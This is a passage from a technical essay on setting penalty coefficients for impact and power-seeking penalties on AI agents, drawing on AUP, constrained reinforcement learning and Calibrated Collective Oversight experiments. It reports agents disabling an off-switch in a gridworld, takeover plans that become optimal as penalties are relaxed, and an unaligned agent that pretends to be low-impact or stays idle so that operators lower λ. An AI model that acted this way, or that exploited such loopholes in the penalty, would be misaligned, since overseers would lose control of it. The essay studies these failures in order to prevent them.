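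Noise in the measurements also reduces the floor. Suppose each overseer's score can be off by a fixed amount, and these amounts add up to σ (sigma). The penalty compares two scores from each overseer, and both can be wrong, so it can be off by as much as 2σ. Overman and Bayati show that the bound then becomes

λ ≥ B/(κ* − 2σ)

where κ* is the smallest penalty on a harmful action when the scores contain no errors. With B = 1 and κ* = 20, a total error of 5 doubles the required λ from 0.05 to 0.1. An error of 8 raises it to 0.25 and an error of 9 to 0.5, which is too high for the useful task. At 10, the formula no longer gives any safe value. Small improvements in measurement therefore matter most when the errors are already large.

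Designers can use a smaller λ if they are willing to allow some slight harms. The bound B/κ excludes every harmful action, however slight the harm. Suppose harm runs from 0 to 1 and the penalty is always at least c times the harm. Then λ = B/(cε) is enough to exclude every action with a harm of ε (epsilon) or more. If B = 1 and c = 20, excluding only harms of 1 takes λ = 0.05, while excluding harms of 0.1 or more takes λ = 0.5. In this example, designers who want to keep the useful task can rule out the takeover but must accept that the agent may cause some smaller harms.

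### Why a sufficient coefficient may leave no useful work

Designers who are unsure about κ will tend to assume a low value, which makes λ higher. If they assume κ = 2 in the three-plan example, they get λ = 0.5. The penalty then far exceeds the reward for the takeover, but it also exceeds the reward for each of the two useful tasks.

Overman and Bayati also derive how large λ must be for the agent to always choose the safe action. It must be at least the highest break-even coefficient of any proposed action in any situation, which is 0.4 in the three-plan example. The result requires a finite number of situations and actions, and a penalty above zero on everything except the safe action. Since they assume that the safe action does no harm, they can prove that a sufficiently large λ always prevents harm. The proof doesn't require the agent to do anything useful at that setting. In their experiments,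 they start with a low λ and let a controller adjust it after each outcome.

Their results show how much usefulness an agent can lose when it always takes the safe action. In the coding experiment, the patches with the smallest budget never contained a planted vulnerability, and 12.0 per cent of them passed the project's tests. An agent that always submitted the most thorough patch passed 29.0 per cent of the time, but 55.0 per cent of its submissions contained a vulnerability. In a text-based adventure game, an agent that always chose the safest action earned an average reward of 35.0, compared with 54.0 for an agent without a penalty.

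Even the safe action could be harmful. The game had no option to do nothing, so the researchers designated the action with the fewest ethical violations as safe and counted only violations beyond that number as harm. If every option involved betraying someone, the agent could do so without any recorded harm. A large λ brings the agent back to the designated action, but designers have to make sure separately that this action is acceptable.

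How much useful work the agent still does at a high λ depends largely on how heavily the measure penalizes that work. The overseers' penalty counts any difference in score, so it penalizes even a patch that every reviewer considers better than the safe one. But packing parcels has no measured effect on the robot's power, so it remains worthwhile at any λ.

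## Starting strict and relaxing the penalty step by step

Designers who can't estimate the reward and penalty of every plan can look for a workable λ by trial. They begin with a λ so high that the agent does nothing. They then lower it in small steps, letting the agent act after each one, and stop at the first setting that produces useful work.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* proposed this search in terms of the impact budget N and called it N-incrementation. Designers start with a small budget, such as one paperclip's worth of change, and raise it one unit at a time. Since λ is 1/N, budgets of 1, 2, 3 and 4 correspond to coefficients of 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25.

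Designers start the search with a strict penalty because an idle agent only wastes some of their time, while a catastrophe may leave no chance to try again. Each reduction in the penalty still carries some risk because, as Turner warned, nobody knows which new plans a larger budget allows until the agent has it.

### How the best plan changes as λ falls

*How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020; TurnTrout is Turner's screen name) provides the mathematics of such a search. In one of its examples, a person can mow a lawn, deliver newspapers or tend a garden. The value of an hour of the person's free time corresponds to λ.

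| Job | Pay | Hours | Net gain at $25 an hour | Net gain at $11.25 an hour | Net gain at $5 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mow the lawn | $20 | 1 | −$5 | $8.75 | $15 |
| Deliver newspapers | $45 | 4 | −$55 | $0 | $25 |
| Tend the garden | $15 | 1 | −$10 | $3.75 | $10 |

At $25 an hour, no job is worth doing. At $11.25, mowing is the best choice, and at $5, the newspapers are. Gardening is never the best choice because mowing pays more for the same hour.

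The newspaper route pays $11.25 an hour on average, so one might expect the person to take it as soon as an hour is worth less than that. But the person could mow instead, and compared with mowing, the route brings in only $25 more for three more hours. The person therefore switches only when an hour is worth less than 25/3, or about $8.33. In general, an agent prefers the costlier of two plans when

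λ < (extra reward)/(extra penalty)

The route looks worse compared with mowing than compared with doing nothing, and TurnTrout proves that this always happens once the agent already has a better-paying option. The route's average of $11.25 an hour combines one hour at mowing's rate of $20 with three hours at $8.33. Since the first hour pays more than the average, the other three must pay less.

These comparisons show that as λ falls, each new best plan has a higher reward and a higher penalty than the one before, so the agent never returns to a plan it has left. When λ is high enough, the agent chooses the plan with the lowest penalty, which is normally to do nothing. If nobody stops the search, λ approaches zero and the agent maximizes its task reward without restraint.

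### The exchange rate between penalty and reward

TurnTrout uses the inverse of λ, which is the amount of penalty the agent will accept for one more point of reward. In the example with a useful task, a larger task and a takeover, the best plan changes three times as this exchange rate rises.

| Change of plan | Extra penalty | Extra reward | Exchange rate | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From doing nothing to the useful task | 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
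| From the useful task to the larger task | 1 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| From the larger task to the takeover | 18 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.017 |

Between exchange rates of 20 and 60, the agent refrains from taking over only while it has useful work to do. At λ = 0.03, for example, the takeover scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so an agent without work would take over. Designers who stopped relaxing the penalty at the first useful behaviour, with λ just below 0.4, would avoid this problem.

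The agent never chooses some plans, whatever the value of λ. If it could also run a project with a reward of 0.8 and a penalty of 10, it would prefer the project to the larger task only at a λ below 0.1/8, or 0.0125, and by then the takeover is already the best plan. Designers who expect behaviour to worsen gradually before a catastrophe may therefore see no change until the takeover.

### The buffer theorem

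A search has a buffer of α if the exchange rate at which a catastrophe could first become the best plan is at least 1 + α times the rate at which a useful plan first does. In the three-plan example, the ratio of these rates is 60/2.5 = 24, so the buffer is 23. Designers can't skip the useful settings if each step divides λ by at most 1 + α.

Nobody could list all the plans open to a capable agent, so TurnTrout gives a way to guarantee a buffer from four numbers:

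- C, the smallest penalty on any catastrophic plan;
- S, the largest penalty on any useful plan, ignoring plans that earn less than another without having a lower penalty;
- the reward of the best useful plan;
- the lowest reward that designers would still accept as useful.

The theorem assumes a finite number of plans and at least one useful plan. In its simplest form, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and doing nothing has no penalty.

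The proof rests on two comparisons. The first works like the bound B/κ: with rewards capped at 1, no catastrophe can be the best plan while λ is above 1/C. The best useful plan, meanwhile, beats any plan that isn't good enough by at least the gap between the best and the lowest acceptable reward, and its penalty is at most S higher. Once λ is below gap/S, the agent prefers the best useful plan to everything that falls short. Dividing the second threshold by the first gives the simplified criterion:

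(C/S) × gap ≥ 1 + α

If catastrophes are penalized at least 10 times as much as useful plans and the gap is 0.3, the left-hand side is 3 and the buffer is 2. The three-plan example has the same proportions, with C = 20, S = 2 and useful rewards from 0.4 to 0.7. The theorem guarantees useful work once λ is below 0.15 and no takeover while λ is above 0.05. The guarantee is cautious, because the agent chooses the useful task as soon as λ falls to 0.4 and the takeover only when λ falls to 0.017.

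A sharper version compares the catastrophe with the least rewarding useful plan instead of with doing nothing. A takeover then adds at most 0.6 to the reward and at least 18 to the penalty, so it can't be the best plan until λ falls to 0.033. The ratio between the thresholds rises from 3 to 4.5, which is a buffer of 3.5. (TurnTrout's text gives 4.5, which is the ratio itself.)

The cap on rewards is essential. Donald Hobson, a reader of the essay, imagined a plan with an impact of 10^50 and a utility of 10^1000, and suggested a hard limit on impact instead of a penalty. Turner replied that utility can't exceed 1, and that the penalty works if the theorem's conditions hold.

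The gap matters as much as the ratio of penalties. Turner expected that reasonable plans could earn an agent at least about 20 per cent of its maximum reward, because people would reward it for doing what they want. If designers would accept almost any result above zero, the gap is about 0.2, and with a buffer of 2 the penalty on catastrophes must be 15 times the penalty on useful plans. With a gap of 0.02, it must be 150 times as large. Turner wasn't sure what would happen if the reward for reasonable plans was very low, and these plans do earn a smaller share of the maximum when larger rewards come within the agent's reach.

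Designers also have to accept a range of results. Suppose they insist on a reward of 0.7 at a penalty of 2, when the agent can earn 0.69 at a penalty of 1. The 0.7 plan adds only 0.01 of reward for one more unit of penalty, so the agent won't prefer it until λ falls below 0.01. But the takeover becomes the best plan before then, when λ falls to about 0.016. Designers who were satisfied with a reward of 0.69 could have stopped lowering λ when it was just below 0.69.

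### How the buffer disappears

The buffer depends on how heavily the measure penalizes the takeover. In the next table, only that penalty changes. The useful task still appears at λ = 0.4.

| Takeover's penalty | λ below which the agent takes over | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.017 | 23 |
| 10 | 0.038 | 9.7 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

If the takeover's penalty is 3, no value of λ makes the larger task the single best plan. All three plans score exactly 0.1 at λ = 0.3, and just below that the takeover is best. The useful task is best between 0.3 and 0.4. Designers who start at λ = 1 and halve it each time would skip this range, going from 0.5, where the agent is idle, to 0.25, where it takes over. If they instead raised the budget N by one unit at a time, they would get the useful task at N = 3 and the takeover at N = 4.

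The simplified criterion gives (3/2) × 0.3 = 0.45 in this case, which is less than 1, so the theorem does not guarantee a buffer. But designers can use this result only if they know that the penalty is 3. If they believe it is 20, they will expect a large buffer when there is almost none.

### Where to begin and when to stop

A buffer is a ratio, so it doesn't tell designers where to start. In an exercise by TurnTrout, a team has proved that its agent has a buffer of 1 and plans to start at an exchange rate of 1. The launch could still be unsafe because nothing shows that this rate is strict. Suppose the team's unit is 100 times larger than the one in the three-plan example, which makes every penalty 100 times smaller. The buffer is still 23, but takeover is now the best plan at any λ below 1.67, so an agent started at λ = 1 takes over in the first trial.

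TurnTrout suggests starting with an exchange rate equal to the impact of making one paperclip, and raising it by the same amount each time. This ties the starting point to a harmless act, but it works only if designers haven't overestimated the paperclip's impact. Equal additions also make the first steps proportionally the largest. Raising the rate from one paperclip to two cuts λ by half, while raising it from ten to eleven cuts λ by only 9 per cent. If a useful plan appears at 1.1 paperclips and a catastrophe at 1.9, the second trial, at two paperclips, already allows the catastrophe.

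It may be harder to stop relaxing the penalty than to start. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher who gave feedback on *Towards a New Impact Measure*, pointed out that greedy operators could abuse the procedure. Turner agreed, but he saw no reliable way to find the lowest workable and safe level automatically without building in human values. He still preferred a visible budget to a method with no adjustable setting, where nobody would know beforehand how much impact the agent could have.

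In the three-plan example, operators have a good reason to relax the penalty at first, because lowering λ from just below 0.4 to just below 0.3 raises the task reward from 0.4 to 0.7. After that, the agent does the same work at λ = 0.29 as at λ = 0.02. Operators therefore cannot tell from a long record of safe operation how close they are to the takeover, and each harmless reduction may make the next one look safer than it is.

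The agent might also try to influence the search. Turner considered an unaligned agent with a large budget that pretends to have little impact. Starting small would give designers the same agent with a small budget. He argued that this agent would make the most of its budget, because agents with different budgets wouldn't cooperate. This argument works best if each trial is self-contained. If the agent also counts the reward it could earn after the next relaxation, it may do better by staying idle, at no penalty, until people lower λ.

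### When the measure puts plans in the wrong order

Small steps protect designers only if catastrophes have higher measured penalties than useful plans. Suppose the agent finds a loophole that reduces the takeover's measured penalty to 0.5. The takeover then becomes the best plan at λ = 2, well before any useful task appears at λ = 0.4, so the agent takes over first however slowly designers lower λ.

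Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, described a catastrophe that the own-goal penalty might not penalize at all. An AI in a biology laboratory is rewarded for designing new viruses, and it accidentally lets one escape. The resulting pandemic could kill most people without making the AI any better at designing viruses. The own-goal penalty would apply when the AI reads biology textbooks, which do make it better at its task, but not when it causes the pandemic. Raising λ, however far, would therefore give the AI no reason to be more careful.

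Krakovna used the example to question whether very capable systems would cause catastrophe mainly by seeking power. If they wouldn't, designers can't assume that the plans they fear most will appear late in the search.

### Whether the own-goal penalty leaves a useful middle

Krakovna also suspected that, depending on λ, an agent with the own-goal penalty would either do nothing or simply maximize its reward, because the penalty and the task reward depend on the same goal and so work directly against each other. Such an agent would be useless at every value of λ. She credited the point about the two extremes to Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher.

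This would happen if every plan's penalty were proportional to its reward. With 2.5 units of penalty per point of reward, a plan with reward u would score

u × (1 − 2.5λ)

Above λ = 0.4, every plan scores less than zero, so the agent does nothing. Below 0.4, every plan scores more than zero, and the takeover, which has the highest reward, scores the most.

Shah was one of the critics who found it hard to separate planning ahead from becoming more able to reach a goal. He thought an agent told to avoid becoming more able could only pursue immediate reward. He agreed that keeping an agent's power low would probably work. But he doubted that penalizing the agent's progress on its own goal would keep its power low, unless the penalty was so strong that the agent did nothing.

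The packing robot's behavior is consistent with his argument. Under equation 5, Turner's last version of the own-goal penalty, the robot never becomes idle, but packing earns reward immediately and needs no plan.

For longer tasks, much depends on whether useful work and a takeover begin with the same steps. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 can complete either a ten-step errand for a reward of 100 or a ten-step takeover for a reward of 200, but not both. The agent receives the reward only after the last step, and equation 5 gives the penalty.

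If the two plans share no steps, the agent's attainable value depends only on the takeover, its most rewarding option. Working on the errand brings the takeover no closer than waiting does, so the errand has no penalty. If the errand were the agent's most rewarding option, each errand step would have a penalty of about λ. The nine steps that prepare the takeover have a total penalty of about 8.7λ, so the agent chooses the errand at any λ above about 11.5, however large.

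Now suppose the first nine steps are the same for both plans, perhaps because both require access to a company's servers. The errand and the takeover then have the same penalty, 8.7λ, and the takeover always scores 100 more. The agent does nothing when λ is above about 23 and takes over when λ is below that, so no value of λ makes it choose the errand.

| Steps before the reward | Strict setting | Relaxed setting | Does the errand appear? |
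|---|---|---|---|
| Different for the two plans | Errand | Takeover, below about 11.5 | Yes |
| The same for both plans | Nothing | Takeover, below about 23 | No |

The objection is therefore strongest when preparing for a task would help with a takeover just as much as with the task itself. This may be true of many tasks people would want a capable agent to do, because money, access and computing power are useful for almost any goal.

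Turner had hoped to combine equation 5 with the buffer theorem. If the penalty on every catastrophic plan were at least ten times the penalty on the most impactful reasonable plan, designers could start with a high λ and lower it safely. In the example with shared steps, the ratio of these penalties is 1, so the theorem does not guarantee that lowering λ is safe.

In his reply to Krakovna, Turner accepted that Shah and others had given good arguments against his equations. He still defended the own-goal approach for very capable agents because it helps avoid a loophole in which a device keeps the agent's ability to pursue separate goals constant.

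Krakovna pointed out that Turner had tried equation 5 in only one small test world, and Turner was curious to see it tested more widely. She suggested a test world like the strawberry task, where researchers would have to show that the agent can do the job without taking over and doesn't just switch between takeover and idleness as λ changes.

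## Testing behaviour across a range of coefficients

To see how behaviour depends on λ, researchers run a sweep, training the same agent several times with different coefficients and comparing what it does. Few sweeps of power penalties have been published, and they use small simulated worlds.

### Five small levels

Turner and colleagues ran their sweep on grids with a few dozen states. The agent can move in four directions or do nothing, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps. Each level has one side effect to avoid: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or blocking a pallet. A score hidden from the agent deducts 2 points for the side effect.

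The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a value estimate for each combination of state and action and corrects it after each step. It learned these estimates for its penalized task and for 30 random auxiliary goals. It moved at random for 4,000 episodes, then mostly took the action with the highest penalized value for the next 2,000. The default settings were λ = 0.67 and γ = 0.996.

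Finishing a level with a goal cell earns a reward of 1 and incurs a penalty of λ, so the agent gets a net reward of 0.33 at the default λ of 0.67 and never finishes when λ is above 1. That limit depends on the task reward. If reaching the goal earned 0.5, the agent would stay idle even at the default.

The discount factor, γ, also affects how strict a given λ is. If an auxiliary goal gives reward only in one distant cell, a step away from that cell lowers the goal's value by 0.4 per cent at γ = 0.996 but by 10 per cent at γ = 0.9. The same λ therefore penalizes ordinary movement about 25 times as heavily at the lower γ. Turner and colleagues found that the penalty on movement was substantial at low discount factors. In the crate level, the agent performed best at a γ of about 0.996. Closer to 1, it needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values.

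### Two thresholds for one off-switch

In the off-switch level, the agent can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is for it to leave the level unfinished. With the original penalty, the learning agent disabled the switch and finished the level when λ was at most 1, but left the switch alone when λ was higher.

Above λ = 1, the agent leaves its off-switch alone because it no longer gains by finishing the level. The penalty for disabling the switch has little effect on this choice, since it is only about 0.004λ in the earlier example with attainable values of 250 and 249. Designers who started with a high λ and lowered it until the agent finished the level would therefore stop at a setting where the agent disables its off-switch.

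Simulating several steps of inaction solved the problem without a higher coefficient. Planning agents that did this with a perfect model of the level left the switch alone at λ = 0.67.

Turner's trial of equation 5 used the same level. That agent disabled the switch only when λ was at most 0.125. If the route to the goal has about eight steps, each with a penalty of about λ, the total penalty is 8λ, which exceeds the reward of 1 once λ is above 0.125.

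We can't conclude that equation 5 is eight times as strong as the original penalty, because the two use different units and measure different goals. Changing the unit alone can greatly change the threshold. On an ordinary errand at γ = 0.996, a coefficient of 0.125 with the value lost by waiting as the unit gives the same penalty as a coefficient of about 31 with the Q-value of waiting as the unit.

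### Raising λ during training

SafeLife is a larger test world based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, move and die by simple rules. The agent earns reward for creating cells in marked areas or removing red ones. It earns nothing for preserving the fragile green patterns nearby, so damage to them is the measure of side effects.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained AUP agents there with a single auxiliary goal. They raised λ steadily from 0.001 to 0.1 over the last 3.9 million of 5 million training steps, the reverse of starting with a strict penalty and relaxing it. They wanted the agent to learn its task first, because an agent that faces a high penalty too early has no time to adapt and stops acting. The method suits a simulation, where early side effects do no harm.

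Their formula doesn't divide the penalty by a unit, so its coefficients aren't comparable with those from the small grids. If auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, attainable value at their discount factor of 0.97 can change by as much as 33 points. A coefficient of 0.1 could then produce a penalty of 3.3 points, whereas the penalty for losing all auxiliary value in the small grids was exactly λ.

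The researchers let λ rise to a final value of 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 5 on an easy creation task. At 0.1, the agent earned 98 per cent as much reward as an agent without a penalty and caused just over half the side effects. At 0.5 it became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Since 0.1 was the lowest final value tested, the results don't show how far λ could fall before the side effects return.

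The researchers tuned their settings on only this task and used them on three others. With λ rising to 0.1 each time, side effects fell to 39 per cent of the unpenalized agent's level on one task and 63 per cent on another, but only to about 75 per cent on a removal task. Results varied even on the tuning task, where a separate comparison gave 28 per cent instead of just over half. Turner and colleagues noted that results seemed to depend on which random levels an agent trained on, so in a sweep over a few levels, chance differences can look like effects of λ.

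### When success hides a change in behaviour

The most detailed published figures are for a simpler penalty that doesn't measure power. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, penalised the agent by λ for every cell that differed from its starting state, excluding the agent's own cell and its goals. The next table shows their results for removing red cells in levels where "spawners" keep producing new yellow cells. Task success and disruption are fractions of the maximum, and episodes stop after about 1,000 steps.

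| λ | Task success | Episode length | Disruption of green cells | Disruption of yellow cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

At λ = 0.5, disruption of the yellow cells rose tenfold, because the agent destroyed new growth to return the level to its starting state. Episodes also became more than seven times as long. Someone who looked only at task success and green cells would miss both effects and see a modest improvement in safety with a small drop in performance.

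In levels without spawners, Wainwright and Eckersley considered λ = 1 a good compromise, although the agents were still far from safe. Success at removal fell only from 0.76 to 0.70 in these levels, whereas it fell to 0.29 in levels with spawners. On a third kind of task, finding the exit, a coefficient of just 0.1 reduced the success rate from 64 to 6.7 per cent without reducing damage to green cells.

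### Choosing the coefficient with a hidden score

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied a penalty for making states harder for the agent to reach. They chose its coefficient by grid search, trying 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 and keeping the best. Reaching the goal earned 50 points, so in a level that pays 1 point the equivalent range would be 0.002 to 6.

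They repeated the search for every penalty in every level and kept the coefficient with the highest average score over the last 100 of 10,000 episodes. This score, which the agent couldn't observe, reflected what the designers wanted, including the absence of side effects. With the coefficient chosen this way, relative reachability led the agent to push a crate aside safely instead of into a corner. A simpler penalty, which applied in full to any irreversible action, failed at every coefficient on the list because both ways of moving the crate were irreversible.

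The search shows that a suitable coefficient exists for a given level, but designers can't repeat the search in a real deployment because they have no score that measures everything they want. If they had one, they could train the agent on it directly and would hardly need a general penalty. They can still choose λ in test worlds with known side effects and use it on new tasks, but the uneven results in SafeLife show how unreliable that can be.

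### Power held by other agents

*The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) is the only study covered here that both tests a range of λ values and reports power separately, but it limits a different kind of power. It penalizes an agent for letting its partners gain power over it, measured by how much a partner could reduce the agent's reward by acting against it for one step.

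In their simplest game, one action earns 3 points but lets the partner take all 3 away, and another earns a secure 2. The first action scores 3 − 3λ after the penalty, so the agent should switch to the second when λ is above 1/3. A larger game offers five sensible choices:

| Reward | Possible loss | Best choice when λ is |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | below 0.2 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.4 to 0.67 |
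| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 | above 1 |

Li and Dennis tested coefficients between 0 and 1, and their trained agents found the best choice at each one. Behaviour changes gradually in this game because the agent always has a slightly safer option with slightly less reward. The small AUP levels lack such options, so agents in them go straight from finishing to not finishing.

In a two-player cooking game, the researchers used only one coefficient per layout. In the ordinary layout, an agent can spoil its partner's soup by adding the wrong ingredient. In the other layout, the ingredients are chemicals, and mixing the wrong ones subtracts 100,000 points.

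| Layout | λ | Task reward without penalty | Task reward with penalty | Power over each agent without penalty | Power over each agent with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 104.9 | 94.4 | 217 and 204 | 86 and 77 |
| Explosive | 0.0001 | 104.7 | 94.2 | 139,950 and 242,364 | 138 and 132 |

The agents gave up about a tenth of their reward in both cases, but the coefficients differ by a factor of 2,500 because the penalty has no unit that scales with the stakes. On the averages in the table, the safer behaviour's lower penalty just offsets its lost reward at a λ of about 0.08 in the ordinary layout and between 0.00004 and 0.00008 in the explosive one, though power varied widely between runs. At λ = 0.0001, agents in the ordinary layout would lose only about 0.02 points for the power their partners had over them, far too little to outweigh the extra reward from the less safe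 behaviour.

The same coefficient can also produce different behaviour under different training methods. The figures above come from agents that paid the penalty at every step. Li and Dennis also trained agents against a partner that turned hostile with probability λ at each step, which in theory is the same objective. At λ = 0.0001, hostile steps were so rare that the agents mostly failed to learn from them. They earned 105.0 points and left one agent exposed to an average loss of about 297,000. A sweep therefore measures the combined effect of λ and the training method.

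### The missing sweep on a large model

A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no sweep of a power penalty on a large language model. The closest experiments vary other penalties. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) penalizes answers whose reward estimate is uncertain. With a coefficient of 0, training behaved much as it did with a standard reward model; 10 worked well, and 50 prevented the model from learning a stable policy. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) varies a penalty on listed bad outcomes, such as an account suspension, from 0 to 20 times its original value. Neither experiment shows the λ at which a language-model agent would stop gaining power.

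### What a sweep should record

At each setting, researchers should record task success, side effects and power gained, since any one of them can change while the others stay almost the same. They should use a different measure of power from the one in the penalty, because otherwise an agent that finds a loophole in the penalty's measure will also look safe in the results. One candidate is empowerment, which measures how strongly an agent's actions influence later states. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates it from records of an agent's text-based interactions. Turner objects that empowerment can change abruptly with the arbitrary choice of how far ahead to look, so researchers would need to check several horizons.

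Researchers should also record the λ at which each measure changes abruptly. A first pass with widely spaced values only narrows down where this happens. In the spawner levels, success fell from 0.70 at λ = 0.5 to 0.29 at λ = 1, so the next values to test lie between those two. Results for individual levels also matter, because an average can make a sudden change look gradual. The average of 0.29 had a standard deviation of 0.36, which suggests that the agent still did well in some levels and achieved almost nothing in others. For each threshold, researchers should report the unit, discount factor, task reward size and training method, so that others can tell whether the same λ would be an equally strong penalty for their agent.

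## Adjusting the coefficient from observed failures

A sweep finds a λ that works in the test levels, but the right value may differ once the agent is deployed. Designers can instead let λ change during use, raising it after a bad outcome and lowering it after good ones. They then choose how often the agent may fail, and that choice determines λ.

### Setting a failure rate instead of a price

The idea comes from constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent has a reward to maximize and a separate cost that must stay below a limit on average. OpenAI introduced *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks, with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If designers set the fine in advance and trips pay well enough, reckless driving may be worthwhile. In the constrained version, they choose an acceptable collision rate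 and raise the fine until the car meets it.

Suppose fast driving earns the car an extra $2 per trip and causes one extra collision in every ten trips. Any fine above $20 per collision deters it. If the extra earnings rise to $20 per trip, the fine must exceed $200. A fixed fine of $50 would then no longer deter fast driving, but an adjustable fine would keep rising as long as there were too many collisions.

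The fine is an example of a Lagrange multiplier, a number that converts a breach of a limit into points of reward. The training procedure updates it at regular intervals:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (average cost − limit))

The floor at zero stops λ from becoming negative, which would reward the agent for causing costs. ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends learning λ in this way because good values differ from one environment to the next. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the largest multiplier at which agents kept more than 75 per cent of their unpenalized return in each of five simulated environments. It was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two. The paper then used each environment's value as a ceiling for the adjustable multiplier. Such a ceiling protects useful work,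 but if deterring a harmful plan takes a higher λ, the agent will go on choosing that plan.

An adjustable λ also tends to swing. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the agent keeps breaking the limit if λ reacts too slowly and becomes overly cautious if it reacts too strongly. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) traces the swings to the update rule, which together with the agent's learning behaves like a weight on a spring. λ builds up while costs are above the limit and is still high when they reach it, so costs fall further than necessary. Then λ drops too far and costs rise again. Stooke and colleagues reduce the swings by making λ also depend on the size of the current breach and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) generalizes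 their method, though its tests are all in simulation.

### How Calibrated Collective Oversight works

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applies this kind of adjustment while the agent is working. Overman and Bayati call their method Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO). The main agent still subtracts λ times the overseers' penalty from its own score for each action and takes the action with the highest result. After each decision, the controller, which sets λ, receives a loss between 0 (no harm) and 1 and updates λ for the next decision.

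The penalty has the same structure as in AUP, with the overseers' scores in place of Q-values for auxiliary goals. An overseer can be a Q-function, a simple rule or a smaller language model, so nobody has to calculate attainable values. But the penalty measures power only if the overseers' scores measure it.

The update rule is

new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

where η (eta) is the step size and α is now the target failure rate, not the buffer from the earlier theorem. With η = 0.1 and a target of 5 per cent, a failure with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a decision without harm lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 harmless decisions to undo one failure, so λ holds steady over time only when one decision in 20 goes wrong.

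The controller can also make up for the missing unit. If every overseer marked out of 100 instead of 10, all penalties would be ten times as large, and a λ one-tenth the size would have the same effect. However, the right step size still depends on the unit. If penalties were ten times smaller, λ would have to rise ten times as far, which would take about ten times as many failures at the same step size. A single λ also can't correct for penalties whose scale varies between situations, whereas AUP recalculates its unit in every state.

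### How many failures the bound allows

The guarantee for CCO comes from a more general theory in *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023). It covers any decision rule with an adjustable level of caution if the rule is "eventually safe", meaning that at some level of caution, average losses become acceptably low within a fixed number of steps. The theory allows several steps because a robot, for example, may not be able to change course at once.

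CCO meets the condition in a single step. When λ reaches the safe threshold, the highest break-even coefficient of any proposed action, the agent takes the safe action, which by assumption causes no loss.

The bound follows from adding up the updates. After n decisions from a starting value λ₀,

λ = λ₀ + η × (total loss − αn)

and therefore

total loss = αn + (λ − λ₀)/η

Above the safe threshold there are no losses, so λ can't rise any further. It can overshoot the threshold by one step at most, as long as it didn't start higher than that. This gives

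total loss ≤ αn + (safe threshold − λ₀)/η + 1

The term αn is the loss that designers accepted when they chose the target. The rest is a fixed allowance for the time λ takes to reach the right level. As n grows, the allowance adds less to the average loss. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses.

Suppose an agent can choose only between the safe action and a harmful one with a penalty of 1. The step size is 0.1, λ starts at 0 and the target is 5 per cent.

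| Reward advantage of the harmful action | Safe threshold | Failures allowed beyond the target rate | Failures in a row before the first safe action | Highest average loss allowed over 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 26 | 27 | 7.6% |
| 25 | 25 | 251 | 264 | 30.1% |

A tenfold reward advantage thus lets the agent fail about ten times as often before the coefficient rises enough to offset it. The bound is nearly tight here, since the agent uses almost the whole allowance. Overman and Bayati use an example of this kind to prove that no analysis could improve the allowance by more than a constant factor for this update rule. Larger rewards can permanently defeat a fixed λ, whereas the controller eventually raises λ enough to offset them. The number of failures before then grows with the size of the rewards, as does the bound B/κ on the coefficient.

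A larger step size shortens this phase. With η = 1, the allowance in the second row falls from 251 to 26. But each failure then raises λ by 0.95. In the three-plan example, the useful task is worthwhile only when λ is below 0.4, so the agent would be idle for about a dozen decisions. Designers could also start λ at the safe threshold, which reduces the allowance to a single failure, but they would have to know the threshold, and the controller is meant for cases where they don't.

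If a harmful action has no penalty, no safe threshold exists and the guarantee doesn't hold. Every failure still raises λ, but this only makes useful actions that do have a penalty less attractive. The agent may then give those up and continue the harmful action.

### Tests in games and in a changing environment

The text-based game mentioned earlier comes from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of adventure games for testing whether agents behave ethically. Overman and Bayati ran CCO on two of these games, *Hero of Kendrickstone* and *Pendragon Rising*, with ten runs of 100 steps each. Five smaller models scored the available actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. λ started at 0 and the step size was 0.1.

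| Setting | Violations, *Kendrickstone* | Reward | Highest λ | Violations, *Pendragon* | Reward | Highest λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 | – | 0% | 250.0 | – |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 0.82 | 6.1% | 316.2 | 0.89 |
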